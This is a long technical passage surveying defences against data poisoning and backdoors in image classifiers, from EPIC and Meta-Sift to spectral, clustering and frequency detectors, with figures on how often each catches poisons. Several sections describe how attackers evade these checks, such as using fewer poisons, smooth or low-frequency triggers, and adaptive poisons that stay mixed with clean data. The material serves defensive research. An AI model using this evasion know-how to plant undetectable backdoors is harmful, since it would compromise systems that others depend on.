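An example has high self-influence if its gradient is large, or if it pushes the model in a direction that the other examples hardly constrain. A wrongly labelled picture often meets both conditions, because no other picture supports its label. Self-influence is therefore useful for finding labelling mistakes, but it may miss a correctly labelled poison if many other pictures in the class support its label.

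EPIC, the filter from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, compares gradients between examples instead. Its designers first looked for the smallest group of poisons that could make an attack succeed without the others. This group included only 8% of 500 gradient-matching poisons when the victim trained a network from scratch, but about 90% of the poisons when the victim trained only the last layer.

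The difference arises because the attacker has to match the gradient of a whole network. That gradient has a huge number of components, and few base images can match it within a small limit on pixel changes. The images that can match it start as different pictures and change in different ways during training, so their gradients end up unlike one another and unlike those of their class. The failed poisons have more similar gradients and form larger groups.

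The effective poisons were not the examples with the highest loss. Dropping high-loss pictures mostly removed clean ones. EPIC looks for isolated gradients as follows:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set S of k representative examples, called medoids, that makes Σᵢ minⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖ as small as possible. The sum runs over all examples i in the class, and j is the closest medoid in S.
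3. Assign every example to its closest medoid.
4. Drop each medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
5. Repeat every few epochs on the remaining data.

EPIC saves time by using only the gradient at the input to the last layer. The table gives the original CIFAR-10 results. Sleeper Agent is a hidden-trigger backdoor that makes its poisons by gradient matching.

| Attack | What the victim trained | Attack success, before and after EPIC | Test accuracy, before and after EPIC |
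|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | New network | 45% → 1% | 95.0% → 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | New network | 78.5% → 11.6% | 94.4% → 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 86% → 1% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Feature collision | Last layer | 40% → 0% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of a ready-made network | 80% → 0% | 92.2% → 92.4% |

The new networks' lower accuracy suggests that EPIC discarded a lot of useful data there, as it did in Han and colleagues' gradient-matching trials. In those trials, deleting the same number of pictures at random would have removed over three times as many poisons as EPIC did.

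Attack success still fell from between 75% and 100% to between 5% and 10%. The few poisons that EPIC removed may have been the effective ones, but the retest does not establish that. At a pixel budget of 8/255, Deep k-NN removed even fewer poisons, yet attack success fell just as far, from 75% to 10%. Accuracy also fell from about 95% to between 88% and 91% with every defence, even though Deep k-NN removed less than 1% of the data. The researchers probably trained the defended and undefended networks differently, so the retest can't show how much of the fall in attack success was due to EPIC.

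The evidence is clearer for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, where accuracy stayed the same. EPIC removed most of the poisons, and attack success fell from at least 95% to no more than 15%.

On Tiny ImageNet, the original paper reported that Bullseye's success rate fell from 40% to 0%, while Han and colleagues found that it stayed at 30%. The first result comes from 10 poisoned datasets and the second from 20, so chance could account for much of the disagreement.

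EPIC's designers expect that an attacker could defeat it only with effective poisons whose gradients stay close together. They think making such poisons would take considerable resources and might weaken the attack, but they did not test this.

### Choosing clean pictures instead of finding poisons

Zeng and colleagues tested whether existing checks could supply the small clean set that many defences start from. They used the checks to pick the 100 least suspicious pictures from each CIFAR-10 class. The attacks all targeted the dog class, so the table gives the share of the 100 chosen dog pictures that were clean. Narcissus and feature collision each poisoned 10% of that class. In the BadNets test, a third of the pictures labelled "dog" were poisons.

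| How the pictures were ranked | Narcissus | Feature collision | BadNets | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 90% | 90% | 66.7% | none |
| Distance from the average picture | 90% | 90% | 63% | 10 seconds |
| Distance from a picture reconstructed from the model | 0% | 72.7% | 62% | 95 minutes |
| Spectral score | 94% | 87% | 76% | 90 minutes |
| Early loss | 82% | 92.4% | 67% | 3.5 minutes |
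| Self-influence | 88.3% | 91.7% | 70.3% | 7 hours |

The spectral score measures how far a picture's features lie along the direction in which features vary most. In the early-loss ranking, a low loss in the first five epochs counts as suspicious, so the 100 chosen pictures are those with the highest loss.

Most of the differences for the clean-label attacks are small. A random 100 pictures from a class with 10% poisons would include 10 poisons on average, with a standard deviation of about three. The spectral ranking chose six Narcissus poisons and 13 feature-collision poisons, both close to that range. Early loss did clearly worse than chance on Narcissus, choosing 18 poisons. Choosing the 100 pictures closest to the reconstructed picture did worst, since all of them were Narcissus poisons. The model had probably learned the trigger as part of what a dog looks like, so the reconstruction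 contained it.

The early-loss ranking did better on other data. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test on traffic signs, celebrity faces and three subsets of ImageNet, with both Narcissus and feature collision. In all ten cases, early loss selected fewer poisons than random choice. On traffic signs, it cut their share by two thirds for Narcissus and by 90% for feature collision. Correctly labelled poisons seem to have a somewhat lower early loss in most datasets, but the difference is too unreliable to guarantee a clean set. Results for self-influence also varied. It selected no poisons from the label-consistent backdoor on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs it selected more than twice as many feature-collision poisons as random choice.

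#### Why a good detector can be a poor selector

A detector discards the most suspicious pictures in a ranking, while a selector keeps the least suspicious ones as a clean set. Suppose a class contains 4,500 clean pictures and 500 poisons, and a check places 480 of the poisons among the 1,000 most suspicious pictures. Discarding those 1,000 removes 96% of the poisons. But if six of the 20 missed poisons are among the 100 least suspicious pictures, a clean set made of those 100 is only 94% pure. High detection rates elsewhere are therefore compatible with the figures in the table.

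For example, in two tests of early loss on BadNets, Anti-Backdoor Learning took the pictures with the lowest loss, and all of them were poisons, while Zeng and colleagues took those with the highest loss and did no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues do not mention using a loss floor, but even if all the lowest-loss pictures were poisons, a few other poisons could still have a high loss.

A loss ranking can also fail to detect poisons but still work well for building a clean set. When Zhang and colleagues used confusion training on a ready-made network, the low-loss pictures were a mix of clean and poisoned ones, and the check identified none of the BadNets or Blended poisons. The pictures with the highest loss were all clean.

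A single poisoned picture in a supposedly clean set can make a defence fail. One detector that learns from 100 clean pictures caught 99.95% of BadNets poisons when all 100 were clean, but only 3% when one of them was poisoned.

### How Meta-Sift splits a dataset

Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to select a pure set. They reason that a model trained only on clean pictures should do badly on poisoned ones, because poisoning changes the pictures, the labels or both. They therefore look for the split of the data that makes a model trained on one part perform as badly as possible on the other.

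This is a two-level optimisation. The inner level trains a model on a chosen part B. The outer level chooses B to make that model's loss on the remaining pictures as large as possible:

B* = arg max_B Σ_{z ∉ B} L(θ*(B), z), where θ*(B) = arg min_θ Σ_{z ∈ B} L(θ, z)

Here z is a picture with its label, L is the loss and θ*(B) is the model trained on B. B must contain the same number of pictures from every class, because otherwise the search could produce a high loss by leaving out a whole class, such as dogs. B must also contain at least half the data, because poisons are assumed to be a minority.

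Nobody could train a model for every possible split, so Meta-Sift approximates the answer:

1. Train a classifier for one epoch on all the data.
2. Give each picture a weight between 0 and 1, where a high weight means that it probably belongs in B. A small second network computes the weight from the picture's loss.
3. Go through the data once more in small batches. For each batch, try a training step with the current weights, adjust the second network to increase the loss on low-weight pictures, and then repeat the training step with the new weights.
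4. Repeat the whole process with different random seeds, typically to get five pairs of networks.
5. Have each pair score a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every picture. Average the scores and choose the highest-scoring pictures in each class.

In the main CIFAR-10 test, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 pictures under each of 12 attacks, including Narcissus, feature collision and the label-consistent backdoor. None of the selected pictures were poisoned in any of the three runs per attack. Its selections from the traffic signs, faces and ImageNet subsets were also free of poisons. The CIFAR-10 selection took about eight minutes.

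With 10% of a class poisoned, 100 pictures chosen at random would contain no poisons only about once in 38,000 attempts, so this result is not luck. Zeng and colleagues also report selecting no poisons with 1% of the class poisoned, but that is weaker evidence because a random choice would contain none 37% of the time.

#### Where the 100% stops

The chosen set must be small to stay pure. For the Narcissus attack on traffic signs, purity remained high up to about 2,000 pictures, or 5% of the data, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge is too little to train a good model directly. The method also depends on poisons being a minority. It still chose a pure set when 40% of the dog class was poisoned, but at 50%, about 29% of the chosen dog pictures were poisons under the Narcissus attack and 19% under the feature collision attack.

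The researchers also tested poisons with added noise that made a clean model fit them well. Meta-Sift again chose no poisons. But the noise reduced Narcissus's success rate from 100% to less than 10%, so the Narcissus test doesn't show whether Meta-Sift could resist a disguised clean-label backdoor that still works. The disguised BadNets poisons are a better test because they kept a success rate of around 90%.

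*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out that using Meta-Sift to find poisons requires knowing the share of poisons or guessing a threshold, since the method only ranks pictures. When Han and colleagues discarded the 1,000 lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 pictures, they caught few of the clean-label poisons, though at least twice as many as random deletion would have. Feature collision succeeded as often as before, and Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 25% to 40% of trials. These results don't contradict the 100% purity, which concerns the highest-ranked pictures.

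Zhang and colleagues tested Meta-Sift as a selector, using networks with ready-made features. They report that their method consistently outperformed it and the other methods they tried. Their method makes its first selection without using loss, choosing pictures that belong to the largest cluster of their class in every layer examined and keep the same neighbours from layer to layer. When they selected 1% of each class, the set contained no poisoned pictures in 212 of 225 tests. Only one of the seven attacks on the training data, SIG, was clean-label.

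## Spectral and clustering checks on learned features

Nearest-neighbour, loss and gradient checks mostly test one example at a time, but a curator can also examine a whole class to see whether its feature vectors form one group or two. The features usually come from a network trained on the suspect data, because that training makes backdoor poisons stand out. If a trigger reliably indicates a label, the network learns to respond strongly to it, which shifts the features of all pictures containing the trigger in a similar direction.

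### How Spectral Signatures works

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, described a trace that they believed "all known backdoor attacks" left in a network's features. Their check looks for this trace as follows:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Take all the pictures with one label, record each picture's feature vector h, and subtract the class average μ.
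3. Find the direction v along which these vectors vary most.
4. Give each picture the score ((h − μ) · v)², which is its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisons the curator expects.
6. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network on what is left.

The original tests used CIFAR-10 pictures with a small coloured mark and a wrong label, such as an aeroplane labelled "bird". Tran and colleagues tried 18 backdoors, adding either 250 or 500 poisons to a class of 5,000 for each. Overall, the check removed 97% of the poisons when there were 250 and 99.8% when there were 500. After retraining, the trigger produced the attacker's label about as rarely as in a network trained on clean data.

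The number of false alarms depends mainly on the quota. With 250 poisons, the check removes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed pictures are clean. Those clean pictures make up 7% of the training set, although the removal hardly changed accuracy. The check also removes its quota from a dataset with no poisons, so it can't show whether the data is poisoned.

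The check worked on learned features because the poisons had in effect added a new direction of variation, stronger than any natural one. When the researchers added the poisoned aeroplanes to the birds, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along the top direction, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest was then 1,207, close to the old maximum. The same check failed on raw pixels because the pictures varied too much for a small mark to stand out.

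In the published NeurIPS (2018) reviews, one reviewer remained concerned that the researchers had not tested whether unusual clean pictures in a class would mislead the check. The researchers did merge cats and dogs into one "pets" class to increase its natural variation, and the check still missed at most six poisons in each of those tests.

### Why small numbers of poisons escape

The check depends on the poisons adding enough variance to determine the top direction. Suppose that, along some direction, the clean pictures of a class have variance σ², and a share α of the class is poisons with the same variance but a mean shifted by Δ.

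The poisons pull the class average towards themselves by αΔ. The clean pictures are then centred αΔ from the average and the poisons (1 − α)Δ from it. The extra variance is the average of the squares of these distances, weighted by the size of each group:

(1 − α)(αΔ)² + α((1 − α)Δ)² = α(1 − α)Δ²

The total variance along the direction is therefore

σ² + α(1 − α)Δ²

The table shows the result for Δ = 4σ, in a class of 5,000 pictures.

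| Share of poisons | Number of poisons | Increase in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 144% |
| 5% | 250 | 76% |
| 2% | 100 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 8% |

The check works only if the variance along the poison direction is larger than the clean pictures' variance in any other direction. Frogs differ in colour, pose and background, so suppose that one of these differences, such as background, has a variance of 1.5σ². With 5% poisons, the variance along the poison direction is 1.76σ², and the check finds it. With 0.5%, it is only 1.08σ², so the check measures background instead and removes frogs with unusual backgrounds. The check switches from one direction to the other at about 3.2%, or 160 poisons. Near that point, a small drop in the number of poisons can make it fail almost completely.

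At 0.5%, a curator who knew the right direction and flagged everything more than 3σ from the average along it would catch about 21 of the 25 poisons and wrongly flag about 13 clean pictures. The hard part is finding that direction. Narcissus needs only about that many poisons.

Tran and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If no direction has a variance above σ² within either group, the check separates the groups whenever

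Δ² ≥ 6σ²/α

This condition requires a shift of about 11σ for 5% poison and about 35σ for 0.5%. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the check can work with smaller shifts, as in the example.

Spectral checks can miss poisons in tabular data as well as in images. *CatBack* (2025) describes a backdoor for models trained on tables. Spectral Signatures failed to find its poisons in more than 75% of cases, and lower poison rates made them harder to detect.

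### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed dividing each class's training examples into two groups. They record the output of the network's last hidden layer for each example, reduce it to ten numbers, and run k-means, a standard method that places each point in the group with the nearest centre.

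K-means always produces two groups, even when every picture is clean. The curator therefore has to decide whether one of the groups is poisoned, and Chen and colleagues tested three ways to do so:

- **Size.** If at most a certain share of a class could be poisoned, a group smaller than that share is suspicious. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, but in the worst cases the split was 30% to 70%.
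- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how clearly two groups are separated. It was at most 0.11 for clean classes and usually at least 0.13 for poisoned ones, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.
- **Retraining.** The curator trains a new network without one group and has it classify that group. If the group consists of stop signs labelled as speed limits, the new network will mostly recognise stop signs.

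Retraining was the most reliable of the three. It is less promising for clean-label poisons, because a new network may well classify a correctly labelled frog as a frog, and the whole group would then pass as clean.

In the original tests, clustering on learned features sorted 99.97% of examples correctly when 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering on raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned, or on film reviews with 10% poisoned. All these attacks used wrong labels and high poison rates.

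Clustering needs a larger share of poisons than Spectral Signatures does, for a similar reason. K-means searches for the split that removes the most variance. In the example above, where poisons make up 5% of the class, separating them from the clean frogs removes 0.76σ². Splitting the frogs in half along their natural variation removes about 0.95σ², if that variation follows a bell curve. K-means would then separate out the poisons only if they made up more than about 6% of the class.

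### How SPECTRE amplifies a weak signal

If natural variation hides the poisons, a curator can try to cancel it out. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) does this by whitening the features, which means rescaling them so that clean pictures have the same variance in every direction.

If the frog example instead has 2% poison, the variance is 1.31σ² along the poison direction and 1.5σ² along the natural one, so Spectral Signatures picks the wrong direction. Whitening divides each figure by the variance of the clean pictures along that direction. This leaves a variance of 1 along the natural direction and 1.31 along the poison direction, so the poison direction now has the largest variance. At 0.5% poison, its variance would be only 8% larger, and chance differences among dozens of directions could still hide it.

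The curator doesn't know which pictures are clean, and so can't measure their variance directly. Using the variance of the whole class would defeat the purpose, because dividing 1.31 by 1.31 removes the very excess that the check is looking for. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which repeatedly discards points that distort the result, to approximate the clean data. The full procedure is:

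1. Reduce the features of a class to the k directions with the most variance, because a robust estimate for thousands of dimensions would need far more pictures than a class contains.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean pictures robustly, and whiten all the features with them.
3. Score each whitened vector h by hᵀQh / tr(Q), where Q = exp(4(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1)). Here S is the covariance of all the whitened vectors, I is the identity matrix, ‖S‖ is the largest variance in any direction and tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The score counts every direction but gives most weight to those with excess variance.
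4. Repeat for different values of k and for every class, and choose the combination with the highest average score.
5. Remove the highest-scoring pictures from that class only, again 1.5 times the expected number of poisons.

In one test, Hayase and colleagues changed a single pixel in 125 pictures of trucks and labelled them "deer". Spectral Signatures found none of the 125, clustering found 11 and SPECTRE found 122. Retraining after SPECTRE reduced attack success from 63% to zero. Attack success rose to more than 80% after the other two checks, because those checks had removed mostly clean deer pictures, so the poisons made up a larger share of the class.

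Robust estimation accounted for much of the improvement in that test. In a separate comparison, whitening with the ordinary covariance found 51 of the 125 poisons, while the full method found 124.

SPECTRE also misses some poisons. The researchers tried a version of the attack in which each poison contains only part of the trigger. They tested nine pairs of classes with 125 poisons each, and for three pairs SPECTRE found at most one poison. The researchers suspect that in such cases the network had merged the clean and poisoned features in an earlier layer.

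### Clean-label backdoors that the checks expose

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes spectral and activation filters as effective against many poisons with wrong labels or visible patches. The filters should work less well on correctly labelled poisons, because a network that can recognise a deer without the trigger is less likely to learn a strong response to it.

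The label-consistent backdoor is an exception by design. The attacker makes the deer hard to recognise, so the network has to rely on the trigger. Hayase and colleagues tested the attack with three ways of doing this. Two add noise, one with a limit on its ℓ2 norm and one with a limit on its ℓ∞ norm, and the third uses an image generator to blend in another class. The table gives the number of poisons that each check removed from a class with 5,000 clean pictures.

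| Version | Poisons | Attack success without a check | Spectral Signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise | 500 | 88% | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| ℓ2 noise | 250 | 93% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| ℓ2 noise | 125 | 84% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| ℓ2 noise | 62 | 86% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 250 | 89% | 250 | 245 | 250 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 125 | 74% | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 62 | 47% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
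| Generator | 250 | 58% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| Generator | 125 | 68% | 28 | 20 | 125 |
| Generator | 62 | 26% | 0 | 2 | 62 |

Spectral Signatures found every noisy poison when there were 250 but almost none when there were 125. The variance example predicts this sudden failure. The attack still worked well with 125 poisons, so an attacker could get past the two older checks, but not SPECTRE, by using fewer poisons. With 31 poisons, SPECTRE missed all those made with the generator, but no version of the attack succeeded more than about 5% of the time.

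The researchers gave each check some help. They set every quota from the true number of poisons and specified for the clustering check which of its two groups contained the larger share of them. SPECTRE had to identify the attacked class on its own, and it did so correctly in every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time. With 125 poisons, it removed about 63 clean pictures, or just over 1% of the class.

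Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran the same checks on the label-consistent backdoor with 150 and 300 poisons in CIFAR-10. False alarms are given as a share of all clean pictures.

| Check | 150 poisons: found / false alarms | 300 poisons: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 94.4% / 4.2% | 100% / 8.5% |
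| Activation clustering | 33.3% / 1.0% | 100% / 0.1% |
| SPECTRE | 100% / 0.2% | 100% / 0.3% |

The figures for 150 poisons are averages over three runs. An average of exactly a third suggests clustering found every poison in one run and none in the other two, which would mean it tends to work completely or not at all. Removing 94.4% of the poisons did not stop the attack, which still succeeded 41% of the time after retraining.

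Spectral Signatures did far better here with 150 poisons than for Hayase and colleagues with 125 noisy ones. The larger number may explain part of the gap, but the networks and layers also differed. Qi and colleagues trained one network with randomly shifted and flipped pictures and one without, and reported whichever result was better for the check, but a curator would not know which network to choose.

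SPECTRE and activation clustering also worked against Narcissus, and both did better against it than SAGE in the 2026 comparison by Han and colleagues. That result measures attack success after filtering, not how many poisons each check found. A spectral ranking was much less useful for choosing a clean subset.

### Clean-label backdoors that the checks miss

Saha and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures against their hidden-trigger backdoor on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, with 100 poisons among 800 clean pictures of the attacked class. They ran the check knowing which class was attacked, and removed the 135 highest-scoring pictures in each pair. The removed pictures were all clean in eight pairs and included 55 and 8 poisons in the other two.

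Poisons made up 11% of the class, so small numbers can't explain this result. If the poisons had been shifted by 4σ, as in the variance example, they would have been easy to find. The researchers attribute the result to the poisons being too close to the clean pictures in feature space. The victim in their main experiments also trained only the last layer, so the features could not change to amplify a signal from the poisons.

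Removing 135 of the 900 pictures at random would have worked better, catching 15 poisons on average, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of catching none. The poisons must therefore have been closer to the class average along the top direction than clean pictures usually were, so their scores marked them as especially normal. Possibly the attacker reduced the poisons' natural variation by pushing them all towards the same group of patched pictures.

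*Checkerboard*, the clean-label backdoor from 2026, produced the same pattern. Spectral Signatures found 0% of its poisons while wrongly flagging 15% of the clean pictures in CIFAR-10 and 19% in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This suggests that these poisons, too, were unusually close to the average. The paper instead attributes the result to the faint trigger, which leaves the poisons overlapping with the clean pictures of their class, but if the two groups overlapped completely, the check should have flagged about the same share of both.

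Sleeper Agent, another hidden-trigger backdoor, was hard to stop without lowering the model's accuracy. According to *Sleeper Agent* (2021), the attack still succeeded 37% of the time after Spectral Signatures, with a test accuracy of 90%. Activation clustering reduced its success to 15%, but accuracy fell to 72%, probably because clustering has no fixed quota for removals and can discard a large part of a clean class when k-means divides it unevenly. Both checks may have reduced the attack's success, since it succeeded 78.5% of the time without a defense in the separate tests of EPIC.

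Wicked Oddities also remained a problem in 2026, since SPECTRE and activation clustering did even less than SAGE to stop it.

### False alarms in recent tests

A check that works very well on one dataset can still raise unexplained false alarms on another. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) combines the two older methods and tests them on small chest X-rays, 1% of them poisoned. A randomly chosen poisoned image had a higher spectral score than a randomly chosen clean one 98.6% of the time. Clustering found 99.6% of the poisoned images, and every image that both methods flagged was poisoned.

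However, with some random training seeds, the method flagged pictures in clean CIFAR-10 data, though not in clean X-rays. As a safeguard, the clustering step flags a group only if it contains less than 35% of its class, but k-means can split a clean class so that one group falls below that limit. The paper does not establish what caused the false alarms. A suspicious group in CIFAR-10 is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not proof of poisoning.

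### Poisons that stay mixed with the clean data

All these checks assume that training separates poisons from clean pictures. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who controls only part of the training data can prevent that. They designed two attacks that discourage the network from relying on the trigger alone, so that it must also use a picture's ordinary features. The poisons also differ more from one another, which makes them less likely to form a compact group.

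The table compares each attack with an ordinary one that uses the same kind of trigger. It shows the share of 150 poisons that each check found in CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Attack success without a check | Spectral Signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, blended trigger | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Adaptive, blended trigger | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Ordinary, patch triggers | 100% | 62.7% | 0% | 94.7% |
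| Adaptive, patch triggers | 98.8% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

The blended attack's success rate fell by 12.5 points, and the patch attack's barely fell. After SPECTRE and retraining, the adaptive attacks still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time. False alarm rates hardly changed, because the quotas stayed the same and the checks removed clean pictures in place of the poisons they missed.

Using fewer poisons was not enough by itself to evade detection. SPECTRE still found 84% of the poisons when the ordinary blended attack used only 50. Hiding the poisons more thoroughly also made the attack less effective. As the researchers strengthened the part of the blended attack that weakens the link between trigger and label, SPECTRE's detection rate fell from 67% to zero, while the attack's success rate when no check was used fell from 89% to 74%. Strengthening that part further only weakened the attack.

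The results show that a backdoor can work without separating poisoned examples from clean ones in feature space. However, the main poisons in both attacks have wrong labels, which a labeller could notice, so the results do not show that a poison can pass both a label check and a feature check.

The attacks evaded detection less well in some settings. With 1,000 poisons, the checks found many more, because so many similar triggers again produced a strong signal. On another network, VGG-16, Spectral Signatures found more than half of the poisons from each attack. On traffic signs, it found 43% of the blended poisons and 74% of the patch poisons, but also discarded 18% and 25% of the clean pictures, respectively. SPECTRE found none of the adaptive blended poisons on traffic signs, but it also found none of the ordinary blended ones, so this result is little evidence that the adaptive design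 helped.

An attacker who also controls the training can reduce the separation between clean and poisoned features by penalising any difference between them. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested ten models with such backdoors. A detector that examines the finished model found none, and an improved version found 40%.

Even the poisons that Qi and colleagues designed differed somewhat from clean data. The researchers found this difference by using their knowledge of which pictures were poisoned to draw the best flat boundary between the two groups. A curator doesn't know which pictures are poisoned, but could look for other evidence in the pictures themselves or in the network's weights, where adaptive attacks may also leave traces.

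## Frequency and pixel-statistics checks that need no poisoned model

Spectral and clustering checks usually require the curator to train a network on the suspect data first. Other checks examine only the pictures, so the curator can run them before any training. Because they ignore labels, a correct label doesn't help a poison evade them. Most rely on regularities in ordinary pictures that even an invisible alteration may disturb.

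### How a picture divides into coarse and fine detail

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Patterns with a low frequency change slowly across the picture and carry its large shapes and shading. Patterns with a high frequency alternate every pixel or two and carry fine detail. For one colour channel of an N × N picture, with the value g(x, y) at each pixel, the strength of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

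D(u, v) = w(u) w(v) Σ g(x, y) cos[π(x + ½)u / N] cos[π(y + ½)v / N]

The sum runs over all pixels. The factor w(0) is √(1/N), and w(k) is √(2/N) for every other k. The transform loses no information, so a program can recover the original picture from the coefficients.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so most of the energy (the square of D) is in the low frequencies. The energy is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the frequency, so at frequency 30 it is about 1/900 of what it is at frequency 1.

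Adding a trigger to a picture adds the trigger's frequency coefficients to the picture's. Suppose a picture's coefficients are about 3 at frequency 1 and 0.1 at frequency 30, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise that moves every value up or down by 16/255 has about the same energy at every frequency, so it adds roughly 0.04% to the picture's energy at frequency 1 but 39% at frequency 30. A small patch with sharp edges also spreads over many frequencies, because low frequencies alone can't reproduce a sharp edge.

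### A detector trained on imitation triggers

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) compared the average discrete cosine transform (DCT) of clean pictures with that of pictures containing one of eight triggers. For all eight triggers, the altered pictures had more high-frequency energy than clean ones. Patches add this energy through their edges, and blended patterns add it because mixing two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Another trigger was a facial feature, such as a smile, added by an image generator. Generators enlarge a small internal image step by step, which leaves traces in the fine detail.

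The researchers then trained a network to distinguish the DCTs of clean pictures from those of altered copies. They made the copies by adding a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow or a faint second picture. None of the eight triggers appeared in the training data, although the white rectangles and faint second pictures resemble two of them.

The table shows the share of triggered pictures that the detector caught. Half of each test set was clean, so the false alarm rates in the last row follow from the reported accuracy.

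| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 90.5% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Coloured square | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Watermark | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Small natural picture | 99.6% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Blended cartoon | 96.3% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Faint noise over the whole picture | 99.99% | 100% | not tested |
| Changes to a few pixels | 100% | 99.9% | not tested |
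| Generated facial feature | not tested | not tested | 100% |
| False alarms | 2.3% | 12.1% | 1.4% |

The detector trained on DCT-transformed images had an average detection rate of 98.5%. A detector trained on ordinary pixels caught only 1.4% of the white squares in CIFAR-10 and none of the changes to a few pixels. Both detectors had the same information, but the DCT arranged it so that the triggers were easier to learn.

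In a training set of 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with 500 poisons, a detector with these error rates would flag nearly all the poisons and about 1,140 clean pictures. With traffic signs, it would flag one clean picture in eight.

These tests did not include feature collision or gradient matching, so the 98.5% figure does not apply to either method. Both add optimised noise to their poisons, and that noise may well leave similar traces.

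### What counts as normal detail depends on the dataset

A detector trained on CIFAR-10 caught almost all the triggers in traffic signs, but it also flagged 63% of the clean signs. Zeng and colleagues then trained it further on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies. The false alarm rate fell to 17%, but detection of the blended cartoon fell from 96% to 46%.

The frequency detector did much worse in other researchers' tests. *VDC* (2023), which proposes a different way to clean datasets, compares it with several other checks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 74% of poisons on average and wrongly flagged 18% of clean pictures. Attacks on models retrained on the filtered data still succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 98% without a check. With 100 classes from ImageNet, the detector caught 95% of the poisons from one attack but no more than 3.4% from any of the other five. With ImageNet's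 dog breeds, it did hardly better than chance, flagging 45% of the clean pictures and 50% of the blended poisons.

One reason may be that the detector had fewer clean examples. Zeng and colleagues used the whole CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 pictures, while each check in the later comparison had only 4% of the data, or about 2,000 pictures.

The amount of natural detail in the images also affects detection. In tests reported in *MDTD* (2023), a DCT detector worked almost perfectly on photographs of house numbers, which contain few frequencies. On detailed photographs of flowers, it flagged nearly every clean picture.

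### Triggers without excess fine detail

Zeng and colleagues also tested their detector's limits by designing smooth triggers, which add almost no high-frequency content. Blurring existing triggers gave an average attack success rate of only about 76%, but a trigger they optimised to be smooth reached 97% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on traffic signs, with 10% of the training data poisoned.

The detector caught only 55% of the traffic signs with the optimised smooth trigger. After it was trained further on examples of that trigger, it caught 86%, with about the same false alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, training on the smooth trigger also helped the detector recognise blurred triggers it had never seen, and it caught 89% of them on average. Training on a single blurred trigger did not help in this way. The researchers found that pictures with the smooth trigger were the closest to clean ones in the detector's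 output, so learning to separate them also separated the easier cases.

Later results show that placing a trigger in the low frequencies is not enough to hide it. The FIBA attack changes the low frequencies but still leaves a recognisable pattern. According to *3S-Attack* (2025), a frequency detector caught over 98% of FIBA's pictures in tests on traffic signs and animals. It caught similar shares of BadNets and BppAttack pictures, but only 4% to 6% for WaNet and about 1% for a new trigger confined to a small, irregular set of frequencies. Activation clustering could still expose the new trigger, because a network trained on the poisons responded to it differently.

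Tajalli and colleagues found that WaNet and BppAttack both generally change the image only slightly, but none of the ten input measures they used is a frequency measure. WaNet's smooth warp mostly moves existing edges, while BppAttack's dithering adds fine grain, which may explain why the frequency detector finds BppAttack so easily.

*Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) reports that its trigger leaves the average DCT looking like that of clean pictures, whereas FIBA causes a visible colour shift. This evidence comes from comparing plots by eye, so a trained detector might still find a difference.

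Removing high frequencies from the pictures has a similar limitation. *Checkerboard* reports that this filtering suppresses its standard trigger but that a lower-frequency version largely survives.

Having the poisoned model helps detect some of these attacks. *Don't FREAK Out* (Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) examined which frequencies most affect a backdoored model's answer. Its check caught 90% of FIBA's pictures with a false alarm rate of 5%. But for WaNet, it flagged 2.3% of the triggered pictures and 2.0% of the clean ones, so it could not tell them apart.

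### One poisoned reference picture

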